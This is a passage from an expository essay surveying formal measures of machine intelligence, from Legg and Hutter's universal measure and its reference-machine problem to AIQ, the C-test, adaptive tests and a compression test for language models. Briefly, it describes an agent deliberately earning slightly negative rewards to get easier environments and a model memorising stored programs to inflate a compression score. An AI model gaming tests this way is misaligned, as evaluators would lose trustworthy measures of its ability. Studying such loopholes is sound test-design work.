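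The same commenter described two physical theories that fit all observations so far, and an experiment that would tell them apart but destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how likely that theory is, so no fixed amount of exploration is right for every prior. The commenter wanted an agent with a prior "better than merely universal", but nobody in the discussion could say which prior that was.

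## Can the arbitrariness be removed?

To choose a prior that is better than merely universal, we would need a reason to prefer some universal machines to others. One candidate is simplicity. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting a machine's internal states and tape symbols, which would exclude a machine with chess built in but still leave many others. A Turing machine with 7 states and 4 symbols has 28 rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule either halts the machine or picks a new state, a symbol to write and a direction to move, so there are 57 options per rule and about 10^49 possible machines. Most of them are useless, but the universal ones can assign different complexities to the same environments, and a difference of three bits can be enough to reverse a ranking.

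### Machines that imitate one another

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to derive the preference from the machines themselves. A rigged machine, like Hibbard's machine for chess, could have a one-bit program for a string of a million coin flips. It would print the string if the program is 0. If the first bit is 1, it would run the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine.

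The rigged machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs the whole string, about a million bits, to imitate the rigged one. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, so a random process in which machines imitate one another should seldom arrive at them.

In this process, a universal machine reads a single bit and then handles the rest of its input exactly as some other machine would, so the bit in effect turns it into that machine. At least one of the two possible bits leads to another universal machine, and if both do, a coin flip decides between them. Repeating the step gives a random walk over all universal machines. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares, called a stationary distribution, would serve as weights that nobody had to choose. Averaging over all machines with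 these weights would give every string a single probability, and so a complexity that didn't depend on any one machine.

Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. The proof constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which each leads to the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. If the chance of leaving the chain were 1/4 at the first machine, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, a walk starting at the first machine would have a 58 percent chance of staying on the chain forever. A walk that stays on the chain never returns to a machine it has visited, so no machine can have a fixed long-run share. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

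The method can work for a restricted set of machines, but then someone has to choose the set. Müller shows that for every set that works, renaming the outputs gives another that works equally well. For example, every machine in the set could print one string wherever it used to print another, and vice versa. Müller argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will leave at least this ambiguity. With environments in place of strings, renaming can swap the complexities of two environments, and such a swap reversed the ranking in the three-bit example.

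The argument seems less conclusive for environments than for strings. A string of bits can stand for anything, so no way of naming strings is special. An environment consists of particular observations and rewards, and most people would agree that chess is more complicated than a game that rewards alternating between two buttons. But there is no such agreement about environments of similar complexity, and when successive versions of a program score close together, their ranking is likely to depend on those environments.

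Renaming the environments would not affect equal weights, but they are possible only for a finite set of environments. One such set contains all deterministic environments that last ten cycles, offer two actions and give a reward of 0 or 1 after each action. At every step, exactly half of the environments that fit the history will give a reward of 1, whatever the agent does next. Every program therefore averages a total reward of 5, and rewriting it can't change its score. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) proves a result of this type, usually called a "no free lunch" theorem, for a version of universal intelligence based on finite-state machines. The paper also shows that the original measure can't be unbiased without some constraint on the universal machine.

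### Short compilers in both directions

Leike and Hutter consider a more modest constraint. Choose a machine U, and accept another machine only if U can imitate it with a short compiler and it can imitate U with a short compiler. (A compiler here is the fixed piece of code that makes one machine run another's programs.) This should exclude machines that have very short programs for complicated and unusual environments. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the compiler lengths for their own badly behaved machines:

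| Machine | Bits U needs to imitate it | Bits it needs to imitate U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference machine for a lifetime of m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic machine for policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

On the indifference machine, every program has the same score. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, this machine's compiler for U is 1,000 bits long, so limiting compilers to 100 bits would exclude the machine. The dogmatic machine, which makes AIXI follow π by leading it to expect the loss of all future reward if it deviates, is harder to exclude because its compiler for U can be only 10 bits long when ε is 0.001.

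The compiler's length in the other direction depends on the policy. If π is a look-up table with 10^27 entries, U may need an enormous compiler. But "never press a button" is a very short program, and 0.001 also has a short description. The rest of the length is K(U) and a constant, neither of which depends on how strongly the machine favours π. A limit on compiler length can therefore exclude dogmatism about elaborate policies, but probably not dogmatism about doing nothing. A limit below 10 bits would exclude that too, but by Kolmogorov's estimate it would also exclude most reasonable machines.

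The rule is also symmetric, because it requires short compilers in both directions. If the dogmatic machine is acceptable relative to U, then U is acceptable relative to the dogmatic machine, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either as the starting point. Leike and Hutter conclude that the rule "just pushes the choice" to the reference machine.

### Rewards and punishments

A constraint can still remove one bias. Alexander and Hutter allow rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can punish agents, and require every agent's expected total reward to stay between −1 and 1. Each environment has a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. Each agent also has a mirror image, which acts as the agent would if its rewards and punishments were swapped. If an agent earns 0.4 in some environment, its mirror image earns −0.4 in the mirror-image environment.

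Given a suitable encoding, a small change makes any reference machine symmetric. Every program gets one extra bit at the start. If the bit is 0, the machine runs the rest of the program as before, and if it is 1, the machine also swaps rewards and punishments. An environment and its mirror image now have the same complexity, and Alexander and Hutter prove that

Υ(mirror image of π) = −Υ(π).

An agent that ignores its rewards is its own mirror image, so it scores exactly 0. For example, an agent that always presses left might earn 0.4 in one environment, but it would earn −0.4 in the mirror image. These rewards cancel out because the two environments are equally complex. If their complexities were 5 and 7 bits instead, the agent would have a net gain of about 0.009.

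Under some universal mixtures, a program that does nothing can score close to 1. On a symmetric machine it scores 0, and only a program that responds to its rewards can score above 0.

Alexander and Hutter also argue informally that a measure should be symmetric, meaning that a program π and its mirror image should have equal and opposite scores. They think it would be strange if a program and its mirror image had the same score, unless that score was 0. A program could flip a coin at the start, then act as π after heads and as π's mirror image after tails. This program is its own mirror image, so it should score 0. Its score should also be the average of the other two, so those two must be equal and opposite.

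A policy can't choose between two agents by coin flip and then stick to the choice, because it has nowhere to store the result. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* solves this with an agent that infers from its own past actions which of the two it has been acting as. For example, an equal mixture of "always left" and "always right" presses left in the first cycle with probability 1/2. If it does, its history fits only "always left", so it presses left from then on. The paper proves that, under every measure that adds up weighted values, such a mixture's score is the weighted average of its members' scores. If it is unclear whether a program's latest rewrite is an improvement, the program can mix the old and new versions in this way, but the mixture won't score higher than the better of the two.

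Symmetry fixes the zero point of the scale but little else. Because the extra bit works on any machine, both machines in the three-bit example have symmetric counterparts. If the two versions do equally well in all the mirror images, the old version leads by about 0.04 on one symmetric machine and the new version by about 0.08 on the other. Alexander and Hutter outline a similar construction for relabelling actions, so that swapping the left and right buttons leaves an environment's complexity unchanged. Such constructions can remove further biases, but a machine symmetric under every renaming of environments would have to give all environments equal weight.

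A negative score also raises the question of what the scale should measure. Someone who answers every question on a true–false test wrongly probably knows the answers, and Alexander and Hutter regard the absolute value of Υ as an equally valid measure of the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction. Suppose a rewrite accidentally reverses the sign of the reward inside a program. Its score on a symmetric machine falls from 0.3 to −0.3, which is a disaster for anyone who relies on the program. The absolute value stays at 0.3. The program is as skilled as before, and a one-line correction would restore its original score.

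Even the sign of a score can be impossible to compute. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which one environment and its mirror image dominate the score. The agent can enter the code of a Turing machine, and its total reward is then 0.5 if that machine eventually halts and −0.5 if it runs forever. A general method for finding the sign of Υ would therefore solve the halting problem, since it could determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no program can do. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether the sign is computable on any symmetric machine.

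### Ranking agents by the opponents they defeat

In another 2011 paper, Hibbard proposed a measure that doesn't weight environments. Alexander and Hibbard restate it and develop several variants in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021). The agent is a predictor that plays against an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time and then see each other's choice. The predictor wins if the digits match. It "learns" an evader if, from some round on, it wins every time.

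An evader with enough computing time can work out what a given predictor will choose and do the opposite, so no computable predictor learns every evader. Hibbard therefore groups evaders by running time. The time limits come from a published list of the primitive recursive functions, roughly those a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Level m contains every evader whose running time eventually stays below a limit based on the first m functions on the list. A predictor's score is the highest level at which it learns all the evaders.

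For each level, there is a predictor that reaches it. In round n, the predictor simulates the first n programs on a list of all programs, each for a limited time, and copies the next output of the first one that agrees with everything the evader has done so far. A wrong program can mislead it only once, because the error eliminates that program. If the evader's running time stays within the limit, the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

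The game has no best player, because, as Alexander and Hibbard note, for any predictor one can easily construct another that learns all the same evaders and at least one more. By this standard, a rewrite can bring a gain without any loss. Leike and Hutter showed that this is impossible when every reward in every environment counts, but it is possible here because early mistakes don't matter.

For the same reason, the measure misses many improvements. A rewrite that reduces a predictor's mistakes against each evader from a billion to ten doesn't change its score. A predictor that fails against even one evader at level 1 scores 0, however well it does against the rest. Alexander and Hibbard add that a gain of one level is little indication of how much harder the new evaders are, and that all sufficiently strong predictors get the same score, infinity.

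The arbitrary choice is now the list of functions. Alexander and Hibbard treat the list as one of many ways to measure how fast running times grow. Computer scientists usually measure this growth with big-O notation, in which a running time is O(n²) if it eventually stays below some constant multiple of n². A predictor could be rated O(n²) if it learns every evader with such a running time. These ratings make fine distinctions, but they are not numbers.

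Real numbers wouldn't work as ratings. Suppose the functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on had ratings above 0, 1, 2 and so on. The function whose value at n is f₀(n) + f₁(n) + … + fₙ(n) outgrows all of them, so its rating would have to be higher than every whole number. Ordinal numbers can provide such ratings because they continue beyond the whole numbers, first with ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and, much later, ω² and ω^ω. One standard hierarchy matches ω with the function n, ω² with n², and ω^ω with nⁿ. Another grows much faster, so it can rate stronger predictors but distinguishes less finely among weak ones.

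Changing the hierarchy does less damage than changing the reference machine. It can turn the ranking of two versions of a program into a tie but can't reverse it. This holds if both hierarchies count computing steps in the same way and if, of any two time limits, even from different hierarchies, one eventually stays at or above the other. Suppose the new version ranks higher on one hierarchy. Then it learns every evader below some limit f, while the old version misses one. For the old version to rank higher on another hierarchy, it would have to learn every evader below some limit h, while the new version missed one. But this is contradictory, because if h is the larger limit, the old version also learns every evader below f, and if f is the larger, the new version also learns every evader below h.

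But no general procedure can compare versions by this measure. Suppose the old version always predicts 1, and the new version predicts 1 until some program M halts, then switches to a much stronger prediction method. The new version scores higher if and only if M halts, so a procedure that could always tell which version scores higher would solve the halting problem.

To apply the measure to general-purpose programs, Alexander and Hibbard would instruct a program to act as a predictor and then cut off all input except the evader's choices. In theory, each version of a program could take this test. They acknowledge that a program might be poor at this game but very intelligent in other ways.

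### Letting environments vote

Alexander's ultrafilter method, which comes from election theory, also avoids weights. It counts each environment as a vote for the agent that earned more reward there. Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns voting rules in which a unanimous preference always wins and the result between two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. With finitely many voters and at least three candidates, the only such rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter decides everything. With infinitely many voters, other such rules exist, and they correspond to free ultrafilters.

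Reward in a single deterministic environment would be a poor sole basis for comparing agents' intelligence. Alexander shows that for any agent, some other agent earns the same reward there while ignoring its observations, by replaying the first agent's actions.

The voting method has an advantage over averages when a program consists of separate modules. Suppose module A runs in environments whose first observation is an even number, and module B runs when it is odd. The two kinds of environment have equal weight, and a rewrite replaces both modules.

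| | Value in even environments | Value in odd environments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each old module on its own | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New module A on its own | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| New module B on its own | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Program with the old modules | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Program with the new modules | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A program can get worse as a whole even when each of its two new modules is better on average than the one it replaces. Alexander proves that if the comparisons use an ultrafilter instead of an average, the program improves whenever both modules do. The serious drawback is that the result then depends only on the even environments or only on the odd ones.

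The ultrafilter and the list of environments are both arbitrary choices, and the choice of ultrafilter can decide which of two versions ranks higher. Suppose the list contains every computable deterministic environment, and the versions act differently at some point where there is still reward to earn. Infinitely many environments reward only the old version's action, and infinitely many reward only the new version's, because the size of the reward can vary in infinitely many ways. Any infinite set of environments is a winning bloc under some free ultrafilter, so some free ultrafilters rank the old version higher and others rank the new version higher.

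Alexander accepts that different choices can lead to different rankings and suggests that they may measure different types of intelligence. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to keep a rewrite. Alexander also calls the method "not useful for doing concrete computations".

### An agent that designs another agent

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) uses no environments and scores agents by what they know about ordinals. Programs can stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and a program that prints only that program stands for 1. In general, if everything a program prints stands for an ordinal, the program stands for the smallest ordinal above all of those. A program that keeps printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever therefore stands for ω. An agent's level is the smallest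 ordinal above those of all the programs it knows stand for ordinals.

Alexander conjectures that reaching much larger ordinals takes more intelligence, because it requires spotting a pattern in the earlier programs and finding a creative way to go beyond it. The agents are idealised in that they know all the logical consequences of what they know, believe nothing false, and have unlimited time to list everything they know.

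Under this measure, a designer has a higher level than its successor if it knows the successor's code and knows that everything the successor knows is true. Such a designer can write a program that prints every program the successor knows to stand for an ordinal. Since the designer knows that all the printed programs do stand for ordinals, it knows that the new program does too, and this ordinal is larger than any that the successor knows.

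A descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so a chain of designers that each vouch for the next in this way must end too. For example, if a designer at level ω vouches for a successor at level 1,000,000, at most a million further generations can follow. Alexander concludes that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, even if one rejects the measure, because the result about chains doesn't involve intelligence.

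One objection is that, after its creation, the successor can learn things the designer doesn't know. Alexander replies that the successor will have made only finitely many observations at any given time, so someone could tell the designer what they were. But this puts only the newly informed designer above the successor, and the designer might have ranked lower when it wrote the code.

The assumption that the designer knows its successor to be truthful is very strong. The theorem doesn't cover a designer that has only tested its successor or considers it probably reliable. Alexander points out that two designers can also avoid the theorem if each writes part of the code and keeps that part secret from the other. An agent of this kind can't even vouch for an exact copy of itself, since by an earlier theorem of William Reinhardt it can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. Like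 the Löbian obstacle, the result limits what a designer can know about its successors more than what they can do.

The measure could in principle rank successive versions of a program, but it reflects only one, arbitrarily chosen kind of mathematical knowledge. A successor might plan better than its designer, learn faster and beat it in every game they play, and still rank lower because the designer knows a larger ordinal. A program can also rise in level without becoming more capable at anything else. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent knows that a certain program stands for a very large ordinal because its mathematics professor told it so.

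## What happens when the formula is run as a test?

None of these repairs removes the choice of reference machine, so anyone who wants a score must choose one. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and the computer scientist Joel Veness chose BF, a programming language with eight single-character instructions. The instructions move a pointer along a tape, change the number in the current cell, read input, write output and loop. BF is simple, and random BF programs are easy to generate. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), uses a random sample of these programs as environments and averages the rewards an agent earns in them.

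### Sampling programs

The test works as follows:

1. Draw random symbols until the symbol that ends a program comes up. One further random bit decides whether to reverse the sign of the program's rewards.
2. Throw the program away if it has no instruction for reading or none for writing.
3. Let the program interact with the agent for a fixed number of cycles. In each cycle it reads the agent's actions and writes a reward, scaled to lie between −100 and 100, and an observation. If it needs more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, throw it away.
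4. Record the agent's average reward.
5. Repeat with new programs and average the results.

The limit of 1,000 steps deals with programs that never finish. About 90 percent of programs stay within it. Legg and Veness also added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance.

The program ",..", a very short environment, reads the agent's action and writes it twice, first as the reward and then as the observation. If the tape has five symbols, numbered 0 to 4, action 4 gives a reward of 100 and action 0 gives −100. When the sign of the reward is reversed, action 0 is best. An agent that learns can get close to 100 in both cases. An agent that ignores its rewards scores zero, as on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

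AIQ doesn't need to apply the weights 2^(−K), because it samples programs at random, and a particular n-bit program is drawn with probability 2^(−n). In 10,000 draws, a particular 10-bit program comes up about ten times, so it accounts for about a thousandth of the average, as it should. A particular 20-bit program probably won't come up at all. An environment's share of the sample comes from all the programs that compute it, though the shortest contributes the most. The test therefore works without anyone knowing K, but it doesn't reveal K either, because the program drawn may not be the shortest one for its environment.

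Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimated that about 16 environments with complexities of at most 4 bits would have 95 percent of the weight in Υ. In the BF sample, by contrast, slightly under 40 percent of 200,000 usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, and a significant share had 20 or more. This suggests that a test of this kind need not consist mostly of toy problems, though it doesn't directly refute the estimate, since AIQ discards many trivial programs and a long program can compute a simple environment. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting and could not understand many programs of 30 symbols.

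AIQ also treats reward differently from Υ. Nobody can tell in advance whether a random program will stay within Υ's cap on total reward, and discounting would give the least weight to the late cycles, when an agent has learned the most. Legg and Veness therefore count all cycles equally. As a result, slow learning lowers the score much less than it does under Υ. In a test of 100,000 cycles, five cycles of random play at the start make almost no difference, so a rewrite that removed them would barely raise the score.

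### Two versions, one sample

AIQ is an estimate, so a new version of a program may score higher only because it was given easier environments by chance. Legg and Veness recommend testing both versions on the same environments, a technique called common random numbers. They consider it particularly important when a designer is deciding whether to accept a new version of an agent.

Suppose the old version earns 90, −20, 40 and 10 in four environments, and the new version earns 92, −18, 41 and 13. The rewards vary a lot from one environment to the next, but the new version is ahead by one to three points in each. If D is the difference between the two estimated scores, its variance is

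Var(D) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 × Cov(new, old).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two versions tend to do well in the same environments. It is zero if each version is tested on a separate sample of environments.

For example, suppose each version's rewards have a standard deviation of 50 across environments, and the sample contains 10,000 environments. Each estimated score then has a variance of 50²/10,000 = 0.25. With separate samples, D has a variance of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.71, so a real improvement of 0.5 points could easily go unnoticed. If the versions share a sample and their rewards have a correlation of 0.98, the covariance of the estimated scores is 0.245. The variance of D falls to 0.01 and its standard error to 0.1, so the same improvement is five standard errors. Separate samples would need 500,000 environments each to be as precise.

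The technique works best for small changes. A rewrite that trades one skill for another lowers the correlation, and at a correlation of 0.5 the standard error would still be 0.5. A designer who tries many variants on one sample and keeps the best may also choose one that scored well by luck.

Legg and Veness made the test about four times as efficient by sorting programs into groups by length and certain patterns of symbols, then drawing more from the groups where rewards varied most. They corrected for this uneven sampling when averaging. For one of their agents, programs with ten symbols or fewer fell from almost 40 percent of the sample to 20 percent, and the share with 20 to 40 symbols rose.

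### What the agents scored

In 2011 Legg and Veness compared six agents. Random acts at random, and Freq tracks the average reward for each action but ignores observations. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are forms of Q-learning, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a rough, computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures.

In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the ranking from lowest to highest was Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter episodes, scores were lower and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, though the order of the others stayed the same. Legg and Veness think that MC-AIXI's complex model is slow to learn but ultimately the most powerful. They tried and failed to modify the agent to do equally well in short episodes. If a program replaced HLQ(λ) with MC-AIXI in its own code, the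 change could count as an improvement or a deterioration, depending on the episode length the tester chose.

They also varied two settings of MC-AIXI. Its score rose consistently with search effort, the number of futures it simulates before each action. The score also rose with context depth, which limits the size of the model MC-AIXI can learn, but seemed to level off at a depth of 8. The error bars were too wide to confirm this, and greater depths might help in episodes longer than the 50,000 cycles tested.

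Legg and Veness tested how much the results depended on the reference machine by changing the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, using more cells for observations, swapping the order of reward and observation, and raising the limit on computing steps. The results were qualitatively the same, although agents took longer to learn when there were more symbols. This is weak evidence about reference machines in general, because all these machines are close relatives of BF, and most environments probably have programs of similar length on each of them. A Lisp-like or Prolog-like machine would be a more serious test, and a machine built like Hibbard's could still reverse the ranking. The agents were also quite different from one another, so the results may not carry over to two successive versions of a program, which may be nearly tied.

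*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) repeated the experiments and partly confirmed the ranking. Results were similar for Freq and the three Q-learners but different for MC-AIXI. Changing the number of possible observations made no qualitative difference but, contrary to the original report, changing the number of possible actions had some effect. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and found only limited differences between agents, perhaps because the environments are not complex enough. Thoroughly testing an agent with adjustable settings also requires a computationally demanding search for the best ones.

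*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) tested two agents that learn with neural networks, VPG and PPO. With enough training, their best scores were comparable to that of ordinary Q-learning. With little training, the differences were large. Both agents started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) extended the test to Q-learning with neural networks. If such different methods all end up with similar scores, AIQ may be better for detecting that a rewrite made a program learn faster than for detecting that it raised the level the program eventually reaches.

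### Letter series

An older test, the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published in 1998, measures the complexity of each problem instead of sampling programs. To make this possible, it replaces K with a variant called Kt, which also counts running time:

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂(steps p takes) : p outputs x }.

Unlike K, this can be computed. Suppose the best program found so far has a total of 12. A 7-bit program can beat it only by finishing in fewer than 2⁵ = 32 steps, so the search can abandon any 7-bit program that reaches 32 steps. The calculation is still slow. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than 2 trillion programs.

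The problems resemble those in IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, g. The designers used only series in which no other pattern was close in complexity to the simplest one. This makes the answers less dependent on the reference machine, since a small change in program lengths won't make a different pattern the simplest.

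People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. That is good evidence that the C-test measures something relevant in humans, but not that it does so in machines. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a fairly elementary program that regularly scored close to the human average of 100 on various IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this to confirm that the C-test had important limitations and might cover only a part of intelligence. Legg and Veness add that the C-test's series-completion problems involve no exploration, because nothing the agent does affects what it sees next.

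### A test that adapts to the agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe then designed a test in which agents act. It is an "anytime" test, meaning that one can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. It begins with environments of complexity 1 and gives the agent a microsecond in each. After each environment, the test multiplies the time by 1.5 and adjusts the complexity ξ according to the agent's average reward r, which lies between −1 and 1:

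new ξ = ξ × (1 + r/2).

An average reward of 0.4 therefore raises the complexity by 20 percent, and −0.4 lowers it by 20 percent. No environment comes up twice. The final score is the average reward over all environments.

The adjustment is proportional to the reward to prevent a kind of cheating. If any negative reward lowered the complexity by a fixed step, an agent could earn 1 in an easy environment, then deliberately earn −0.01 to get another easy one, and average about 0.5 without facing a hard problem. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 multiplies the complexity by 1.5, and the agent needs a reward of −2/3 to return the complexity to its earlier level. Alternating between the two rewards gives an average of only about 0.17.

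Unlike Υ, this test rewards speed. Suppose a program needs one second for each action. It can't act in the first 35 environments, so it earns nothing there. If the test stops after 50 environments, which takes about 21 minutes, and the program earns 0.4 in each of the last 15, its score is 0.12. A rewrite that made the program a million times faster could raise its score to as much as 0.4 without making it any better at choosing actions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts interactions instead of time, for testers who want to ignore speed.

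They restrict the environments in two ways. A random agent must average zero reward, and an agent must always be able to affect its future reward, whatever it has already done. The second rule excludes the permanent heavens and hells that Leike and Hutter used to make any program look good or bad. It still allows near copies of them, in which later actions change the reward only slightly, unless the tester also sets a minimum for how much those actions must matter. The rule also excludes many real situations, since some mistakes are irreversible.

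### Twenty people and Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified form of this test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning. Each test had seven environments of three to nine connected cells and lasted 350 steps in total. Two characters called Good and Evil moved in repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The participants had to work out which was which and follow Good. The interface used neutral symbols so that people couldn't recognise Evil from a symbol such as a skull.

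Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex: the correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for the people.

The comparison was generous to Q-learning in some respects. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tried 400 combinations of its settings on similar environments and used a good one. The test also left out adaptation and speed, and its environments came from a much simpler generator than the theory calls for. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not think Q-learning was very intelligent, and they concluded that the test failed to represent the real difference between it and a human. They suspected that the universal distribution was at fault, because it favours very simple patterns and makes any rich interaction improbable. Legg and Veness suggested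 that patterns with a simple random structure suit algorithms particularly well. On either explanation, the result is a serious problem for a yardstick, because the test might register no improvement if a program with the abilities of Q-learning rewrote itself into one with the abilities of a university researcher.

Part of the trouble is that a complex environment may be easy, as Legg and Hutter had noted. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, calls the earlier approximation of difficulty unsatisfactory and proposes to look at policies instead. An environment counts as easy if many simple policies do well in it, and difficult otherwise. To estimate difficulty, Hernández-Orallo generates many policies in a simple language, compresses them to approximate their complexity, and measures how much reward each one earns in tiny worlds made of rows of cells that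 switch on and off. The approach is close to Legg and Hutter's notion of difficulty, but it would be much harder to apply to an environment the size of chess.

### Compression tests for language models

Language models can take a more direct test, because they can write programs. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a sequence of numbers and asked for the shortest program that prints it. If part of the sequence rises in steps of three from 110 to 170, for example, one short instruction can replace 21 numbers. The length of a correct program is an upper bound on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and anyone can check the program by running it.

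The real data consisted of text, human DNA and three kinds of audio, in sequences of 128 bytes. Yoran and colleagues also made synthetic sequences by running random programs in a small language of their own. They tested models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which they called SeqCoder-8B, on a million synthetic sequences paired with the programs that produced them. The table gives the percentage of sequences for which each model wrote a correct program.

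| Model | Real data (lowest to highest of five types) | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.4 to 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 6.5 to 35.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 to 83.8 | 44.7 |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0 to 0.1 | 92.5 |

Even when GPT-4o's programs were correct, they were on average 33 to 94 percent longer than the output of gzip, a standard compression program, on the same data. Yoran and colleagues examined samples of correct programs by hand and found that more than 95 percent of those for real data only repeated the input in some form, compared with 20 percent for synthetic data. GPT-4o's 83.8 percent on one kind of audio therefore mostly reflects accurate copying. SeqCoder-8B did find patterns in the synthetic data, and its correct programs there were 44 percent shorter than gzip's output.

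The training that produced SeqCoder-8B resembles a rewrite that trades one skill for another. SeqCoder-8B's accuracy on synthetic data was 84 points higher than the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's, but its average accuracy on real data was nearly zero, down from about 4.7 percent. It has the higher overall average unless real data get more than about 95 percent of the weight. The loss may be less serious than it looks, since the ordinary model's few successes on real data probably came mostly from copying the sequence. The random programs used for training could spell out at most 125 arbitrary bytes, so SeqCoder-8B had no practice in copying sequences of 128.

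The score still depends on the choice of reference machine, which here means the programming language and the encoding used to measure a program's length. Yoran and colleagues compressed the Python programs with gzip but measured SeqCoder's programs with an encoding designed for their own language, and they attribute part of Python's poor results to gzip. A function from Python's standard library also adds only its name to the measured length. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ by a few hundred bits, which could be a large part of the score for a sequence of 128 bytes, or 1,024 bits.

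Yoran and colleagues argue that the test can't saturate, because nobody can compute K and there may always be a shorter program to find. They also say the compression score can't be gamed, but although a wrong program earns no credit, the size of the model doesn't count, so a model could store good programs for sequences it had already seen. They consider this very unlikely for ordinary pretrained models but possible for models trained on synthetic data or by reinforcement learning, and they propose longer sequences if memorisation becomes a problem. If a program can rewrite itself between tests, drawing new sequences each time and giving the same ones to both versions would be safer.

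## What is gained and lost by fixing the tasks?

A test such as AIQ draws its environments from a programming language, and the language determines which skills count most. The alternative is to choose the tasks directly. Let D be a task distribution, a stated set of tasks with stated weights, fixed before anyone compares the versions. A version's score is its weighted average value on those tasks:

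S(π) = Σ D(T) × V(π, T), with one term for every task T in the set.

The new version counts as better if it scores higher. The scoring formula has the same form as Υ, but the weights are numbers that someone has written down, so nobody has to look for shortest programs.

If D is too large to run in full, a random sample of its tasks is enough. On pass-or-fail tasks, 400 draws give each score a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, and 10,000 draws at most 0.5, however many tasks D contains. People who agree on D and the test conditions can then disagree about the verdict only because of sampling error.

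Fixing the tasks limits the verdict to D. Suppose a fraction q of the tasks in a program's job falls outside D and the rest follow D. If the new version gained g on D but, in the worst case, drops from 1 to 0 on every outside task, its overall change is (1 − q)g − q. The verdict is certain to carry over only if g is greater than q/(1 − q). A gain of 0.06 is safe as long as outside tasks make up less than about 5.7 percent of the job, but if half the job lies outside D, no gain is large enough. The user can at least estimate q by observing the program's work, whereas no one can estimate the constant in the invariance theorem.

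### Choosing the tasks

Legg and Hutter reviewed several proposals of this kind in 2007. The Turing Ratio of Masum and colleagues would compare programs in pairs on a broad range of tasks and rate them like chess players. Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed to call an agent intelligent if it excels at all established intelligence tests for humans. W. D. Smith suggested that researchers invent tests and add them to a common pool. Legg and Hutter objected that all three proposals leave open which tasks belong in the test.

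They also point out that human intelligence tests assume the person taking them isn't a collection of algorithms built to answer common test questions. A computer could be just that, like Sanghi and Dowe's IQ-test program, and be "next to useless" at anything else.

The complaint seems weaker when the aim is to compare two versions of a program rather than to define intelligence. A firm that uses a program to check tax returns can take D from last year's returns without deciding how much tax matters to intelligence. The firm would be mistaken only if it took a higher score as a gain in general ability.

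### Equal weights

Someone who wants general ability but doesn't want to choose tasks might include every possible task and weight them all equally. This can give every program the same score, as with the ten-cycle environments described earlier. Hibbard proved that equal weighting has this result in a model made of finite-state machines, under one condition.

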